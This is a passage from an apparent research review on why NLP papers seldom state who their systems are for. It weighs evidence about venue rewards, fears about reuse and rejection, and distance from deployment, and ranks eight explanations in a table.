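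LeFevre and colleagues also compared the venues' *h5-index*, which is higher when a venue publishes many frequently cited papers. Social-good papers tended to appear in venues with a lower index than other NLP papers did in engineering and computer science, but a higher one in the social sciences. This fits the idea that different fields reward different work, but it also reflects the choice of topic, and a specialised venue may have a low index for other reasons.

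### Whether a narrow statement costs anything

Authors could have a good reason to stay vague. If the consultation team limits its system to family doctors in England, a hospital in Canada may not try it, and a reviewer may consider the work too specialised for a major conference.

There is little evidence that a stated purpose discourages reuse. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees worried that discussing ethics with every customer would drive business away, but others thought a reputation for responsible AI would attract it. Neither opinion is about statements in research papers. In the experiment with model cards on Hugging Face, downloads rose moderately after an employee added detailed documentation.

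Researchers also reuse artefacts whose original purpose they know. BLEU is a metric for machine translation, but one of Zhou and colleagues' interviewees used it for language modelling. In their survey, 57% often or always used metrics from other text-generation tasks, and 59% did the same with datasets. If anything, these researchers seem too willing to ignore an intended use. An explicit warning might discourage more of them, but they would include people whose purposes the artefact didn't suit.

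The fear of rejection has slightly more support. Kann and colleagues believe that reviewers prefer papers resembling their own, and that unusual work has to follow unwritten rules of style. But they provide no data on reviews, and they also think work is hardly ever "too interdisciplinary to get accepted". The study of reviews at NLP conferences found that reviewers often demanded results in languages the authors had never claimed to cover. A clear limit can therefore attract unfair criticism, but the study does not show that it leads to rejection or that limits on users have the same effect.

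Authors may also misjudge what their colleagues want. LeFevre and colleagues cite a survey in which NLP researchers greatly underestimated how many others in the field valued interdisciplinary work. An author could therefore leave out the doctors in the belief that reviewers would prefer it, when those reviewers would have liked to read about them.

A conference could test this by sending reviewers two versions of a paper that differ only in how they describe the system. One would introduce "a system for summarising clinical conversations", and the other "a system that drafts notes for family doctors to edit". If the second version received lower scores, the fear would be justified.

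### The explanations in order of evidence

| Rank | Explanation | Evidence that it leads authors to omit the intended use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The field rewards other things, including leaderboard scores | Moderate: interviews, a survey and counts of papers point the same way |
| 2 | Authors are far from deployment | Moderate: academics and others differ, and one interviewee avoided thinking about users |
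| 3 | Use is someone else's responsibility | Limited: several studies agree, but they mostly asked about harm |
| 4 | Authors want a general-purpose system | Limited: the association is large, but the coding inflates it and the direction is unknown |
| 5 | The benefit seems obvious | Limited: a few interviewees made similar remarks about harm |
| 6 | The relevant literature is unfamiliar | Limited: researchers feel unprepared, but this mainly explains missing evidence |
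| 7 | A narrow statement seems risky | Weak: mostly opinions, with some evidence against the fear about reuse |
| 8 | The data are artificial | Weak: a guess that does not fit hate-speech research |

The order of the first two explanations is debatable. The evidence about deployment is more direct, but nearly all of it comes from one small survey and its interviews, while the evidence about rewards comes from several teams using different methods. The ranking also reflects how well researchers have tested each explanation, not how many papers it accounts for. General-purpose ambitions could prove to matter most once researchers distinguish them from a simple failure to mention the domain.

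Several causes can also affect the same paper. A university team without a partner hospital may choose a leaderboard because it has no doctors to ask, then describe its system as general because the leaderboard uses news. If asked to name a user, a team that already works with doctors could answer in a sentence, but this team would still have no doctors to ask and might simply add "clinicians" to the introduction.
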